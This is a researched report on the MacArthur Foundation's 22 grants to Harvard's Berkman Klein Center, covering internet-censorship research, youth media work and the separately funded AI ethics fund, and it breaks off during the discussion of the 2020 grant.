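# MacArthur Foundation grants to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2003 to 2026

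## The foundation, the center and the record of 22 grants

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago, has given money to the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University for more than twenty years. Its public grants database lists 22 awards to the center since 2003, totaling $15,992,000. Most of that money came while the center was studying internet filtering, online speech and young people's use of digital media. In 2017 the center took up the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), with money from a separate fund whose announced donors did not include MacArthur. The extent of MacArthur's support for work on AI governance at Harvard therefore depends on what its grants were for and how freely the center could spend them.

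MacArthur's money comes from an insurance fortune. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Foundation FAQs*, the papers creating the foundation date from October 1970, and it took over John D. MacArthur's assets, about $1 billion, when he died in January 1978. He let his first board decide what to fund. The endowment is still the only source of the foundation's grants, and the foundation takes no government money and does not solicit donations. The MacArthur Foundation's tax return for 2024 lists assets of $9.31 billion, and its financial overview reports $561.6 million paid out in grants and impact investments in 2025. The board, which has 11 members according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Staff Demographics*, approves a budget for each program, and the foundation makes its grants within those budgets. Its president is John Palfrey, according to Tamonan (2025) in *Who are the MacArthur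 Foundation's top grantees?* Palfrey was executive director of the Berkman Center in 2007, when it announced a $4 million award from MacArthur, still the largest in the record.

The center began in 1997 with a gift from Jack N. and Lillian R. Berkman, and was called the Berkman Center until July 2016, when it added the name of another donor, Michael R. Klein. It started at Harvard Law School and now works across the university. The Berkman Klein Center's *About Us* gives its mission as exploring and understanding cyberspace, and assessing where laws and sanctions are needed. It publishes research, writes software, teaches, and brings in new fellows each year. A faculty member directs the center. In 2023 the director was the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, according to *Jonathan L. Zittrain*, a short notice in the Harvard Crimson (Avalos, 2023). The executive director, Alex Pascal, wrote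 in a letter at the turn of 2026 that the past year's programs had improved the center's understanding of how AI is developing and how it affects society. The center is not a separate legal entity, so MacArthur's tax returns list the grant recipient as the President and Fellows of Harvard College, the corporation that governs the university.

### Kinds of money

A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, such as a conference or a three-year study. Flexible support pays for running costs or for programs that the recipient chooses, within the limits of the award. Descriptions of older grants often use the term "general operations" for this support. An endowment gift adds to a fund that the recipient invests, spending part of it each year, and MacArthur itself is financed by such a fund.

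The difference matters when a recipient changes direction. A 2007 project grant to study government surveillance cannot be counted as funding for work on machine learning ten years later. The center can spend flexible support on any new subject it takes up during the term of the award. An endowment can support new subjects indefinitely, because the fund keeps producing income after the grant ends.

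The Berkman Klein Center's *Funding & Support Policies*, last updated in December 2024, distinguish grants from gifts. Foundation grants typically support specific research. Individuals and companies must give their money as gifts, with no promised products, results or deliverables. In the past the center took corporate gifts for a small number of projects, up to a limit of 10% of its annual budget, but in December 2024 it had no corporate funding. It has also received shares of class-action settlements, which courts sometimes direct to organizations whose work benefits the people affected. That money went to its privacy research; the latest award, in 2017, came from litigation over the data breach at the dating site Ashley Madison. The center and its scholars keep full discretion over how they design the work and spend the money from gifts and court awards. The policy includes no such general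 promise for grants, whose terms depend on the award. Unlike the typical foundation grant, MacArthur's current grant supports operating and program costs rather than a particular study.

The Berkman Klein Center always had large backers other than MacArthur. Its *Past Support* lists about 80 names, including the Ford, Gates and Hewlett foundations, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the US State Department.

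### The record

The table below lists every award in *Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University*, the center's page in the MacArthur Foundation's grants database, as of August 2026. The table mentions the OpenNet Initiative, which was a joint university project that tested and documented state filtering of the internet. It also mentions the Network of Centers, a global group of internet research centers that the Berkman Klein Center helped to found in 2012.

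| Year | Term | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 2003 | 3 years | $600,000 | Digital Media in Cyberspace Project |
| 2003 | 1 year 3 months | $100,000 | Documenting internet filtering worldwide |
| 2005 | 4 years 3 months | $3,000,000 | OpenNet Initiative |
| 2005 | 3 years | $750,000 | General operations |
| 2005 | 1 year | $50,000 | Conference on human rights and the internet |
| 2007 | 4 years | $4,000,000 | Endowment campaign |
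| 2007 | 3 years 8 months | $450,000 | Study of government monitoring of citizens online |
| 2007 | 1 year | $210,000 | Conference and research on citizen journalism |
| 2007 | 1 year 5 months | $50,000 | Internet tampering during Nigeria's 2007 elections |
| 2007 | 1 year | $50,000 | Publicity planning for OpenNet Initiative data |
| 2009 | 1 year 10 months | $960,000 | The internet's impact on Russia |
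| 2009 | 1 year | $450,000 | Youth media policy working group |
| 2009 | 1 year | $170,000 | Research for a US National Broadband Plan |
| 2010 | 3 years | $600,000 | OpenNet Initiative |
| 2011 | 1 year | $500,000 | National effort against bullying |
| 2012 | 7 months | $75,000 | First conference of the Network of Centers |
| 2013 | 2 years | $400,000 | Internet Monitor, case studies, Network of Centers |
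| 2014 | 1 year 8 months | $70,000 | Legal guide for open source software projects |
| 2015 | 3 years | $600,000 | Privacy, corporate data use, harmful speech |
| 2015 | 3 months | $7,000 | Travel to a workshop on surveillance law |
| 2020 | 1 year 6 months | $250,000 | Flexible support: pandemic response, Network of Centers |
| 2023 | 5 years | $2,650,000 | Flexible support for the center |
| **Total** | | **$15,992,000** | **22 grants** |

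The three largest awards account for 60% of the money, while half of the 22 grants were for $400,000 or less. More than half of the total, $8,560,000, dates from 2005 and 2007.

MacArthur also gave most of the money early, making 20 of the 22 grants, worth $13,092,000, between 2003 and 2015. It made no new grant to the center from 2016 to 2019, the years in which the center began its work on AI, though the three-year grant of 2015 ran into 2018. MacArthur was not short of funds in this period, as its yearly awards rose from $243.9 million in 2015 to $314 million in 2018. The two grants made after 2019 come to $2,900,000, about 18% of the total.

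The money is more evenly split when the grants are sorted by kind. Three awards left the center broadly free to choose its work or added to its permanent funds: the general operating grant of 2005, the endowment award of 2007 and the flexible support of 2023. Together they come to $7,400,000, about 46% of the total. The 2020 award falls in between, because MacArthur called it flexible but tied it to two named areas. The other 18 were project grants, worth $8,342,000.

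None of the 22 grant descriptions mentions AI. This is fairly strong evidence that the project grants were not for AI work, since their descriptions specify other subjects. It is weak evidence about flexible support, because you can't tell much from the description of such an award about how the recipient will spend it. The 2023 entry lists the center's standing programs and refers only to "emerging digital technologies", a phrase broad enough to include AI.

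An earlier version of the MacArthur Foundation's *Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University*, which ends in 2020, names the program behind 12 of the 21 grants made by then, and none of those programs was about AI. Six of the grants came from Human Rights and three from Digital Media & Learning. The $4 million grant in 2007 was a MacArthur Award for Creative & Effective Institutions, a prize for the organization as a whole, and the 2020 grant came from a program called Equitable Recovery.

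These are small sums for MacArthur. Its yearly totals from 2003 to 2025 add up to about $6.5 billion, and the center's $16 million is roughly a quarter of one percent of that. The money mattered more to the center, which in 2007 described the $4 million as the largest gift it had ever received from a foundation.

### What the database leaves out

The total probably understates what MacArthur has given. The database lists no grants to the center before 2003, but in its 2007 announcement the Berkman Center thanked the foundation for "a series of grants over the past decade", which would reach back to about 1997. The phrase may be loose, but it doesn't fit well with support that had begun only four years earlier.

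The total may be too high in another respect, because the database records only one recipient for each award and several of the projects had more than one partner. The center ran the OpenNet Initiative with other universities, and the anti-bullying work of 2011 involved New York University and Lady Gaga's Born This Way Foundation. If the center passed part of a grant on to its partners, the entry still shows the full amount under the center's name. MacArthur money could also have reached the center through an intermediary, in which case it would not appear on the center's page. One possible intermediary is the Digital Media and Learning Research Hub, a past supporter of the center that shares its name with one of MacArthur's programs. The entries do not include budgets or accounts, so they do not show how much was spent on salaries, software or events.

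Harvard is also much larger than the center. The foundation's tax returns help here, because a US private foundation must file a Form 990-PF each year listing the grants it has paid. The MacArthur Foundation's return for 2023 has four payments under Harvard's legal name, and none of them is for the center:

- $1,300,000 for a research network on nuclear deterrence theory
- $250,000 for the Project on Managing the Atom
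- $125,000 for training in civics teaching
- $31,700 for a youth summit on climate, equity and health

That is about $1.7 million to other parts of Harvard in a single year, none of it described as AI work. MacArthur's total support for Harvard is therefore larger than its support for the center.

The database also gives a higher amount for the largest recent grant, $2,650,000, than the MacArthur Foundation's returns appear to show. The 2024 return lists the center twice, with what appear to be $450,000 paid that year and $200,000 approved for future payment, a total of $650,000. The 2023 return shows no earlier payment to the center that would account for the other $2 million.

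MacArthur most likely approved a smaller award first and added $2 million to it after 2024, while the database kept the original year. This fits the dates, since the Berkman Klein Center said in December 2024 that its MacArthur grant would end in December 2026, whereas a five-year term beginning in 2023 would run to 2028. The explanation is an inference from two sets of figures, and no announcement confirms it. If it is right, the total of $15,992,000 is still correct, but about three quarters of the award listed under 2023 was added in 2025 or later, when the center was already well into its work on AI.

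## What the grants of 2003 to 2015 paid for

The largest project MacArthur funded at the center was the OpenNet Initiative, which studied how governments block parts of the internet. It received $3.8 million in five related grants, almost a quarter of everything MacArthur has given the center. Most of the other grants paid for smaller projects on subjects ranging from bullying to the Russian internet.

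### The OpenNet Initiative

The center was studying internet filtering before MacArthur funded this research. For *Documentation of Internet Filtering in Saudi Arabia*, Zittrain and Edelman (2002) tried to open about 60,000 web pages through Saudi proxy servers, which relay requests from other computers. They recorded 2,038 blocked pages, including some about religion, health, education and humor. MacArthur's first grant for this research was $100,000 in 2003. It has the same title as Zittrain and Edelman's project *Documentation of Internet Filtering Worldwide*, which became part of the OpenNet Initiative.

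Researchers at Harvard, Toronto and Cambridge founded the OpenNet Initiative, and the Oxford Internet Institute joined them later. MacArthur made its main award, $3 million in 2005, to the center "and its partners", according to the Harvard Gazette's *MacArthur Foundation awards $3 million to Berkman Center, OpenNet Initiative*. The announcement promised four annual reports, an open database and a yearly meeting of experts, but did not give each university's share of the money. The Open Society Institute had given the initiative its first grant, and the Ford Foundation and a Canadian government agency, the International Development Research Centre, also contributed. But *Access Denied* (Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues, 2008), the initiative's first book, credited MacArthur with "the bulk of the funding" for the book.

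The OpenNet Initiative's *ONI Methodology, Tools, and Data FAQ* describes how the testing worked:

1. Researchers compiled two lists of web addresses. The global list was the same for every country and consisted mostly of English-language sites, including many on subjects that governments tend to block. Regional experts wrote a separate local list for each country, with sites in local languages and sites that people had already reported as blocked.
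2. A researcher or volunteer inside the country ran a program that tried to open every address. A control computer in a country that did not filter such material tried the same addresses at the same time.
3. The program recorded the response to each request, including error messages and the text of any page that loaded. Where appropriate, testers repeated the process on different internet providers and over several days or weeks, to rule out ordinary connection faults.
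4. Software and researchers at the University of Toronto compared the two sets of results. Some blocked sites produced a notice saying that access was forbidden. Others produced what looked like a network error, and these took more work to confirm.

The method measured only technical blocking, on a sample of sites at one point in time, and did not cover surveillance or the arrest of bloggers. It also depended on people who took risks. In the preface to *Access Denied*, Palfrey wrote that members of the team working in former Soviet countries had been harassed and arrested, and that one had died "under questionable circumstances".

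The OpenNet Initiative's early country reports found very different levels of blocking. *Internet Filtering in Bahrain in 2004-2005* found only eight blocked sites among more than 6,000 tested. *Internet Filtering in Burma in 2005* found 24 of 37 pornographic sites blocked but only 3 of 27 human rights sites. *Internet Filtering in China in 2004-2005* called the Chinese system the most sophisticated in the world. In April 2005, the initiative's researchers told a US commission that major Chinese search engines removed results by keyword, and that the law required cybercafés to keep records of their customers' internet use for 60 days (OpenNet Initiative, 2005).

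The $3 million award made a much larger survey possible. In 2006 and early 2007 the researchers tested thousands of websites through 120 internet providers, making about 200,000 observations. They left out North Korea and Cuba because testing there was too dangerous. The OpenNet Initiative's *Survey of Government Internet Filtering Practices Indicates Increasing Internet Censorship* (2007) reported filtering in 25 of 41 countries, while *Access Denied* gives 26 of 40, based on nearly the same results. The country table published with the survey lists 25 confirmed cases, and Belarus and Kazakhstan separately as suspected. The book omits Turkmenistan, one of the confirmed cases, and includes the two suspected countries in its total.

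Iran, China and Saudi Arabia blocked the widest range of subjects, and blocked them most thoroughly. South Korea blocked little except sites related to North Korea, and Singapore blocked a handful of pornographic sites. Deibert and colleagues also found that when Pakistan tried to block a single Baloch website, it cut off more than 52,000 others on the same server. Tunisia hid its blocking by showing users a page that looked like an ordinary browser error. Some countries blocked sites mainly around elections, which were also the subject of MacArthur's small grant on Nigeria.

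Saudi Arabia, Tunisia and several other states filtered the internet with SmartFilter, a commercial product, and a chapter of *Access Denied* examined the ethics of doing business in countries that censor. This part of the research is the closest to later debates about AI, because AI companies also face the question of their responsibility for what governments do with their technology. Most of the censorship research has no such parallel.

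Reviewers valued the book mainly as a record. *Census of Cyberspace Censoring* (Schneier, 2008) reviewed it for Nature. Schneier found the 200 pages of country entries "rather dry reading" but called the documentation vitally important. A low score in the survey did not mean that people could speak freely. Schneier pointed out that Egypt, one of the 14 countries with no evidence of filtering, had jailed people for their online activities.

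In a later, more technical assessment, *Characterizing Web Censorship Worldwide*, Gill, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2014) reanalyzed five years of the initiative's data, covering 77 countries and 286 internet providers. They found blocking that the original analysis had missed, partly because researchers had done much of that work by hand. The data also had weaknesses. Researchers had tested at politically interesting moments instead of regular intervals, changed their choice of providers over time, and relied on one harmless website, for train hobbyists, to check that the connection worked. But the reanalysis supported two of the initiative's main design choices. Local lists turned up as much as three to five times more blocking in authoritarian countries, and university networks, which other researchers often tested from, blocked 26% less content on average than ordinary users' connections.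 Four of the six authors worked at the Citizen Lab, Toronto's part of the initiative, so this was not an outside evaluation.

The initiative only partly kept its promise of an open database. It released summary ratings for 74 countries but historically withheld the complete test results, to protect its testers and to avoid helping governments improve their filters. Gill and colleagues released the data behind their own study. Two more books followed *Access Denied*, in 2010 and 2011. MacArthur made its last grant to the initiative in 2010, for three years. In December 2014 the partners announced in *Looking Forward* that they would do no more research under the OpenNet Initiative name. They said they were continuing related work separately and with new partners, and would keep the archive online indefinitely.

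### The $4 million award of 2007

The grants database lists the purpose of MacArthur's largest award to the center as an endowment campaign, but the Berkman Center announced it as support for its second decade and the anchor of its tenth-anniversary fundraising. Palfrey, then the executive director, said the money would help the center pursue "scholarship with impact in the field of Internet studies". The center planned to work on law and innovation, the internet's relationship to civic activity, and technology in developing countries.

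The award came through the MacArthur Award for Creative and Effective Institutions, which made one-time capital grants to existing grantees. MacArthur's staff nominated the organizations, which could not apply. The MacArthur Foundation made 102 of these grants between 2006 and 2016, worth $67 million in all, and says they were usually $200,000 to $1 million each. The center's award was at least four times the usual size. It may have been more like the institutional grants MacArthur made before the program began, which numbered one or two a year and went mostly to larger organizations.

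Lee and Arroyo (2016) evaluated the program for MacArthur in *Recognizing and Advancing Nonprofit Excellence*, using interviews with 30 past recipients and a survey. Recipients valued the money because few other funders would pay for basic needs such as software and accounting systems. They had to put at least 80% toward financial stability, for example through an endowment or a cash reserve, and could spend the rest on things like planning and fundraising. Lee and Arroyo criticized this rule because they thought it favored having money to survive a crisis over building an organization that could adapt. Their findings describe the 79 recipients up to 2013 as a group, so they are only indirect evidence about the center.

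An endowment built with the $4 million could have helped pay for the center's work on AI ten years later, or on any of its other subjects.

### Digital media, young people, Russia and broadband

In 2003, MacArthur gave $600,000 to the Digital Media in Cyberspace Project, the first of its grants in the database that was not about filtering. This is very likely the Digital Media Project in the Berkman Klein Center's *Projects & Tools*, which aimed to educate officials, artists and businesspeople about digital media. The center's publications from those years include a case study of Apple's iTunes store and a paper on copyright after the file-sharing service Napster.

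Two later grants, totaling $950,000, were for work on young people. The first created a working group on youth media policy in 2009. In April 2010 Palfrey and his colleagues danah boyd and Urs Gasser argued in a statement to a US Senate subcommittee that parents and children misunderstood the purpose of the federal law on children's online privacy. The statement fits the grant in subject and date, but the center's list does not connect them.

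The second grant, in 2011, supported the center's partnership with the Born This Way Foundation. MacArthur wanted the partners to evaluate existing anti-bullying programs, develop new ones, and set up training for teachers and mentors. The center held a symposium on youth meanness and cruelty at Harvard Law School in February 2012, when the new foundation officially launched. The two organizations also published a series of research papers edited by boyd and Palfrey.

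The Russian study, which cost MacArthur $960,000, examined the internet's effect on politics, media and society. Its first paper, in 2010, mapped political discussion on Russian blogs. For another, published in March 2012, the researchers collected more than 50 million Russian-language tweets from one year and mapped a network of 10,285 users. The researchers used large-scale data analysis to study Russian society, but did not study the governance of such techniques.

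The 2009 broadband grant paid for research on the framework for the US government's plan to extend fast internet access. MacArthur made the grant through Digital Media & Learning, the program that also funded the work on young people.

### Internet Monitor and the Network of Centers

By 2013 a $400,000 MacArthur grant was supporting Internet Monitor, a free website meant to give independent figures on the state of the internet around the world. The grant also paid for case studies of how such data did or did not influence policy.

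Internet Monitor also studied internet censorship, as the OpenNet Initiative had. For *The Shifting Landscape of Global Internet Censorship* (2017), Clark, Faris and colleagues tested access in 45 countries to 2,046 of the world's most visited and influential websites, along with sites specific to each country, and found filtering in 26 of the countries. They also found that encryption had changed how states censor. Encryption can hide which page of a site a person is reading, so a government may have to block the whole site to block one article. The study came out after the grant's two-year term ended, so MacArthur may have paid for the project's early development but not for this survey.

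The rest of the 2013 grant helped build up the Network of Centers. In 2012, MacArthur had paid for the network's first conference, which the center hosted in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants were to look for ways to work together and for possible joint research. By 2020, the network brought together more than 100 centers, according to the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur made these grants to support internet research in general, but they are indirectly connected to AI through a symposium the network later held on the subject.

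### The 2015 grant on privacy and harmful speech

The last substantial grant of this period came closest to the center's AI work in both date and subject. The $600,000 paid for research intended to shape the policies of governments and technology companies, and the grant was still running when the center began its AI program. MacArthur had paid for related research before, including a project on the forms and effects of online surveillance, but this grant gave more attention to companies. According to the MacArthur Foundation, it had three aims:

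- to reduce the privacy and security risks that arise when governments and companies share data
- to make companies more transparent and accountable in how they acquire and use data
- to address harmful speech online

The second aim has the most in common with AI governance. Companies train AI systems on large amounts of data, and regulators now ask where the data came from and whether people agreed to its use. A researcher who studied corporate data practices in 2016 would find much of that debate familiar. But the grant concerned the data companies held, while AI governance also has to address how a system behaves after training.

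Data sharing overlaps with AI more narrowly. When a government gives hospital records to a company, the privacy problem is the same whether the company uses them for billing or to train a model. But a trained model may also reproduce personal details from the records, a risk that older data-sharing rules did not have to address.

Work on harmful speech is less closely related to AI. The two subjects overlap because platforms use AI to find abusive posts and chatbots can write them. But the main disputes, over which speech is harmful and who should decide to remove it, are older than these systems and arise just as much with human moderators. None of the three aims covers the safety testing of AI systems or their use in decisions such as hiring and sentencing.

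## Who paid for the center's AI ethics work from 2017

In January 2017, a group of technology investors and foundations announced a $27 million fund for work on the ethics and governance of AI, with the center as one of its two academic bases. MacArthur was not one of the fund's donors. The fund gave the center $8.3 million over three years, almost exactly the total of MacArthur's 18 project grants from 2003 to 2015.

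### The AI Fund and its donors

The founders of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the AI Fund) wanted people such as lawyers, social scientists and philosophers to have a say in the development of AI, alongside engineers and companies. The launch announcement from Omidyar Network (2017) lists five donors:

- Reid Hoffman, a founder of the professional networking site LinkedIn: $10 million
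- Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam: $10 million
- the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a major funder of journalism: $5 million
- the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation: $1 million
- Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group: $1 million

Almost three quarters of the pledged money therefore came from the founders of two internet companies.

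The donors expected others to join them, so MacArthur could have joined later, but there is no sign that it did. *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of the first grants, lists the same five donors. A later page from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, as the fund was called after its first year, lists only Knight, Hewlett, Omidyar Network and Hoffman.

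In 2021 the Miami Foundation, which managed the money, hired the research firm Caribou Digital to evaluate the fund. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, list the same four donors and a total of $26 million. They credit the Omidyar share to Luminate, another of the Omidyars' organizations. The missing $1 million matches Pallotta's pledge, so he may never have paid it, though the evaluators give no reason. The Hewlett Foundation's own grant record, *The Miami Foundation*, shows a $1 million grant for the fund in August 2017.

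MacArthur appears in the evaluation only because the evaluators interviewed Eric Sears, who worked there. He told them that AI fellowships mostly went to people already successful in the field, and that few were designed for people from marginalized communities.

This is good evidence that MacArthur did not pay into the AI Fund. Some MacArthur money could still have reached the center's AI work in other ways, such as through income from the 2007 endowment award. But the AI Fund made all its grants to the center between 2016 and 2019, when MacArthur made the center no new grants.

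### How the fund made its grants

The Miami Foundation, a Florida charity that also manages funds for other organizations, handled the daily administration. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* names eight people as the fund's principals. Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen, represented donors. Four others came from the anchor institutions: Urs Gasser and Jonathan Zittrain from the center, and Joi Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi from the MIT Media Lab, a technology research laboratory. The eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

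Half of the principals therefore worked for the two institutions that received 62% of the grant money. The donors intended this because they wanted the anchor institutions to help distribute awards as well as do research. It is not clear whether the center's leaders took part in decisions about its own grants. From October 2017, a steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote, advised on the choice of grantees. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, to coordinate the selection with the two anchor institutions.

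According to Etulain and colleagues, the fund was meant to work with a "Silicon Valley mindset", making quick decisions without much formal process. At first it did not invite open applications. Apart from the annual grants to the anchor institutions, most of the money went to organizations that they or Hwang already knew. The center had incubated one of the first recipients, Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong.

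This saved time in a fast-changing field, but it also favored people with the right contacts. Only 15% of the grantees were outside the United States, and Etulain and colleagues thought the fund should have done more to reach different countries and kinds of organization. They suggested that future funds study the field before choosing grantees, or limit the number of grants to any one type of institution.

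### Where the money went

The AI Fund announced its first grants, worth $7.6 million, in July 2017. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, the two anchor institutions shared $5.9 million, and seven other organizations shared $1.7 million. The anchor institutions were to focus on the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and self-driving cars. The other recipients included AI Now, a New York research institute that planned to study bias and data collection, and a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

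John Bracken, a vice president at Knight, said that each of these grants had deliverables planned for the next twelve months, according to *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by the MIT Media Lab. That made the money closer to MacArthur's project grants than to its flexible support.

The announcement did not show how the center and the Media Lab divided their $5.9 million, but the evaluation gives their totals for the life of the fund:

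| Recipient | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Berkman Klein Center | 3 | $8,314,773 | 36% |
| MIT Media Lab | 2 | $6,167,663 | 26% |
| Other organizations, through the fund's contacts | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| AI and the News challenge | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |
| **Total** | **41** | **$23,325,884** | **100%** |

The center received about $2.8 million a year from 2017 to 2019, and the MIT Media Lab received about $3.1 million a year in 2017 and 2018. Other Harvard programs received $1.3 million, including $700,000 for the Shorenstein Center's work on media manipulation. In total, Harvard received about $9.6 million, or 41% of the grants. About $2.7 million of the $26 million did not go to grants and was presumably spent on staff and administration.

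The fund held its first open competition in 2019. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2019) reports that seven projects shared $750,000. Some were meant to counter false stories on messaging services or AI-generated fakes, and others to help journalists search large collections of documents. Hwang told the evaluators that these grants tended to go to smaller, more experimental projects.

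The center's last annual grant was in 2019, and the last project the fund supported finished in 2022. Some of the work continued. For example, the center's Assembly program, which brought together engineers, regulators and academics, became part of its Institute for Rebooting Social Media. But Etulain and colleagues found that the fund's structure had not led to lasting collaboration between the center and the Media Lab, and that nobody had made an official effort to bring the funded projects together.

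### What the center produced

In January 2020, the center published a comparison of 36 sets of AI principles. Its lead author, Jessica Fjeld, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about a new set every other day. The documents used similar vocabulary, but she could not tell how similar they really were.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compares documents on AI principles from companies, national governments and coalitions of different kinds of organizations, and groups 47 individual principles under eight themes. The themes are privacy, accountability, safety and security, fairness, transparency, human control of AI, the professional responsibility of the people who build it, and the promotion of human values. The center's Cyberlaw Clinic (2019) had already listed these themes when it introduced the project.

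Many of the documents the researchers had collected by June 2019 covered all eight themes, and all covered at least a few. Just under half of the documents collected by then referred to human rights.

Fjeld and colleagues hoped that showing this common ground would help policymakers move toward consensus. They also described differences in how the documents interpreted each principle, since a word like "fairness" can have different meanings in different documents. They acknowledged a "wide and thorny gap" between stating such principles and achieving them. Downes, who writes about online education, objected that the study had chosen corporate and institutional documents and so left out a whole range of opinion. That limits what the study can show about consensus, because agreement among companies and governments is weak evidence of the views of people who oppose some uses of AI altogether.

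An earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), considered the opportunities and risks of AI for human rights. Most similar reports at the time dealt with ethics more generally. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, Schmitt's article for Harvard Law School's news site, described the report as one of the first to use human rights as its framework. Co-author Christopher Bavitz told Schmitt he liked that the research dealt with things already happening instead of far-off science fiction.

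Etulain and colleagues list both reports among the work the AI Fund supported at the center. The Digital Inclusion Lab at Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, also helped pay for the human rights report. No award in MacArthur's grants database matches the subject of either report.

The fund also paid for work aimed at lawmakers and officials. Researchers at the center and the Media Lab studied the risk scores that some US courts use when deciding whether to hold defendants before trial. They wrote to the Massachusetts legislature urging it to study the scores' advantages and disadvantages more thoroughly, and legislators changed a bill in line with the researchers' recommendations. The center also started a forum to teach state attorneys general and their staff about privacy, cybersecurity and AI. Representatives of 36 offices attended its first four meetings.

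The center's influence on international policy is harder to judge. The center reported advising an expert group at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, on AI principles that 42 countries later adopted, but many other people contributed to that process. The evaluators also relied heavily on grantees' accounts of their own work. They interviewed 25 grantees, but only eight of the 37 organizations they surveyed replied.

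### The Rio symposium

In 2017 the center and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro hosted a three-day symposium on AI and inclusion on behalf of the Network of Centers, which MacArthur had helped to start. More than 170 people from over 40 countries discussed diversity in AI and the opportunities and problems AI creates in different parts of the world.

This is the clearest link between MacArthur's grants and the center's AI work, but it is indirect. The AI Fund paid for the symposium. By then, MacArthur had spent less than $475,000 on building up the network, none of it for work on AI.

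The network was still useful to the AI Fund, which planned from the start to work with the network's members as research partners. MacArthur's earlier grants had helped pay for international contacts that the center could use when it took up a new subject, but those grants were not for AI research.

### Criticism of the fund

Some critics thought money from the technology industry had too much influence on the new field of AI ethics. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's group at the Media Lab, made this argument in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame argued that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions on their products.

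Ochigame wrote that a government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles on a new technology, require technical changes that do little harm to profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argued that companies favor the first two options. Research on making algorithms fair suits companies because it suggests that better data or engineering can solve the problem. For example, several US cities banned facial recognition in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require tests for bias.

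Most of Ochigame's evidence about industry pressure concerns another organization, the Partnership on AI. Five large technology companies founded it in 2016, and the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the partnership drafted a statement to California's Judicial Council on the use of risk scores before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed the scores altogether and thought the draft treated them as a technical problem. They urged Ito to leave the partnership. Ito privately agreed that its members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed. The partnership added to the final statement that many experts thought nobody should be detained based on a score alone.

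Ochigame also criticized the AI Fund directly. Most of its money came from Omidyar and Hoffman, who was on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Companies often cited research the fund had supported when they announced their own ethics programs. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article disclosed. Ochigame accepted that some of the research was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences.

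Ito did not respond to The Intercept, and Microsoft declined to comment. The fund's leaders saw its purpose differently, partly as a counterweight to industry. Zittrain told the evaluators that advances in AI would come from whoever had the data or the most PhDs, and he worried that large companies had more of these researchers than universities did.

Some of the fund's grants are hard to reconcile with Ochigame's argument. The fund gave $500,000 to the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, whose campaign helped win at least seven local bans on government use of face surveillance, the kind of law Ochigame thought the industry wanted to prevent. But advocacy groups received about 5% of the money and academic institutions received 80%, so this example cannot settle what the fund did overall. Ochigame gave no example of a donor changing the center's findings. The evidence for industry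 pressure is stronger at the Media Lab than at Harvard.

The criticism became part of a wider academic debate. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's article in *Economies of Virtue* alongside other essays, including one by Corinne Cath and Os Keyes on money and complicity in AI ethics.

### Joi Ito's seats on the MacArthur and Knight boards

MacArthur did have a personal connection to the AI Fund through Ito. He joined the Knight Foundation's board in 2011, according to Knight's *Joichi Ito*, and MacArthur announced his appointment to its own board in February 2012 in *MIT Media Lab Director Joi Ito to Serve on MacArthur Board*. He therefore sat on both boards when the AI Fund began. At the time, he was also one of the fund's principals and directed the Media Lab, which received $6.2 million from the fund.

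Ito resigned from both boards in September 2019, as PBS's *Director of MIT's Media Lab steps down over Epstein ties* reported. The New Yorker had revealed how he concealed donations from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to a child prostitution charge in Florida. MacArthur said in a statement quoted by Alliance magazine that Ito's reported behavior, if true, did not fit its values.

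Ito's board seat mattered because MacArthur's board approves grants as well as general strategy. But MacArthur gave the center much less while he was on the board. It had given $11,940,000 from 2003 to 2011, then made five grants worth $1,152,000 in total from 2012 to 2015, and no more until after he left. These figures give no reason to think that his position brought MacArthur money to the center's AI work, though they cannot show what he said in board meetings.

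Stephanie Bell-Rose, a Knight trustee, also came to serve on both boards when she joined MacArthur's in 2021, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Board of Directors*. By then the AI Fund had made its last annual grant to the center.

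## MacArthur's flexible support since 2020 and its own AI grantmaking

MacArthur resumed supporting the center in 2020, after four years without a new grant. Its two awards since then gave the center more freedom than most earlier awards did, so some of the money may have gone to work on AI. MacArthur also built up its own AI governance grant program, but the recipients it named in 2026 did not include the center.

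### The grants of 2020 and 2023

The 2020 grant gave the center $250,000 over 18 months for its Digital Pandemic Response and the Network of Centers. The Digital Pandemic Response aimed to help governments and companies decide how to use digital tools and data against COVID-19. The center could choose how to spend the money within these two areas, but a general study of AI would have fallen outside them.

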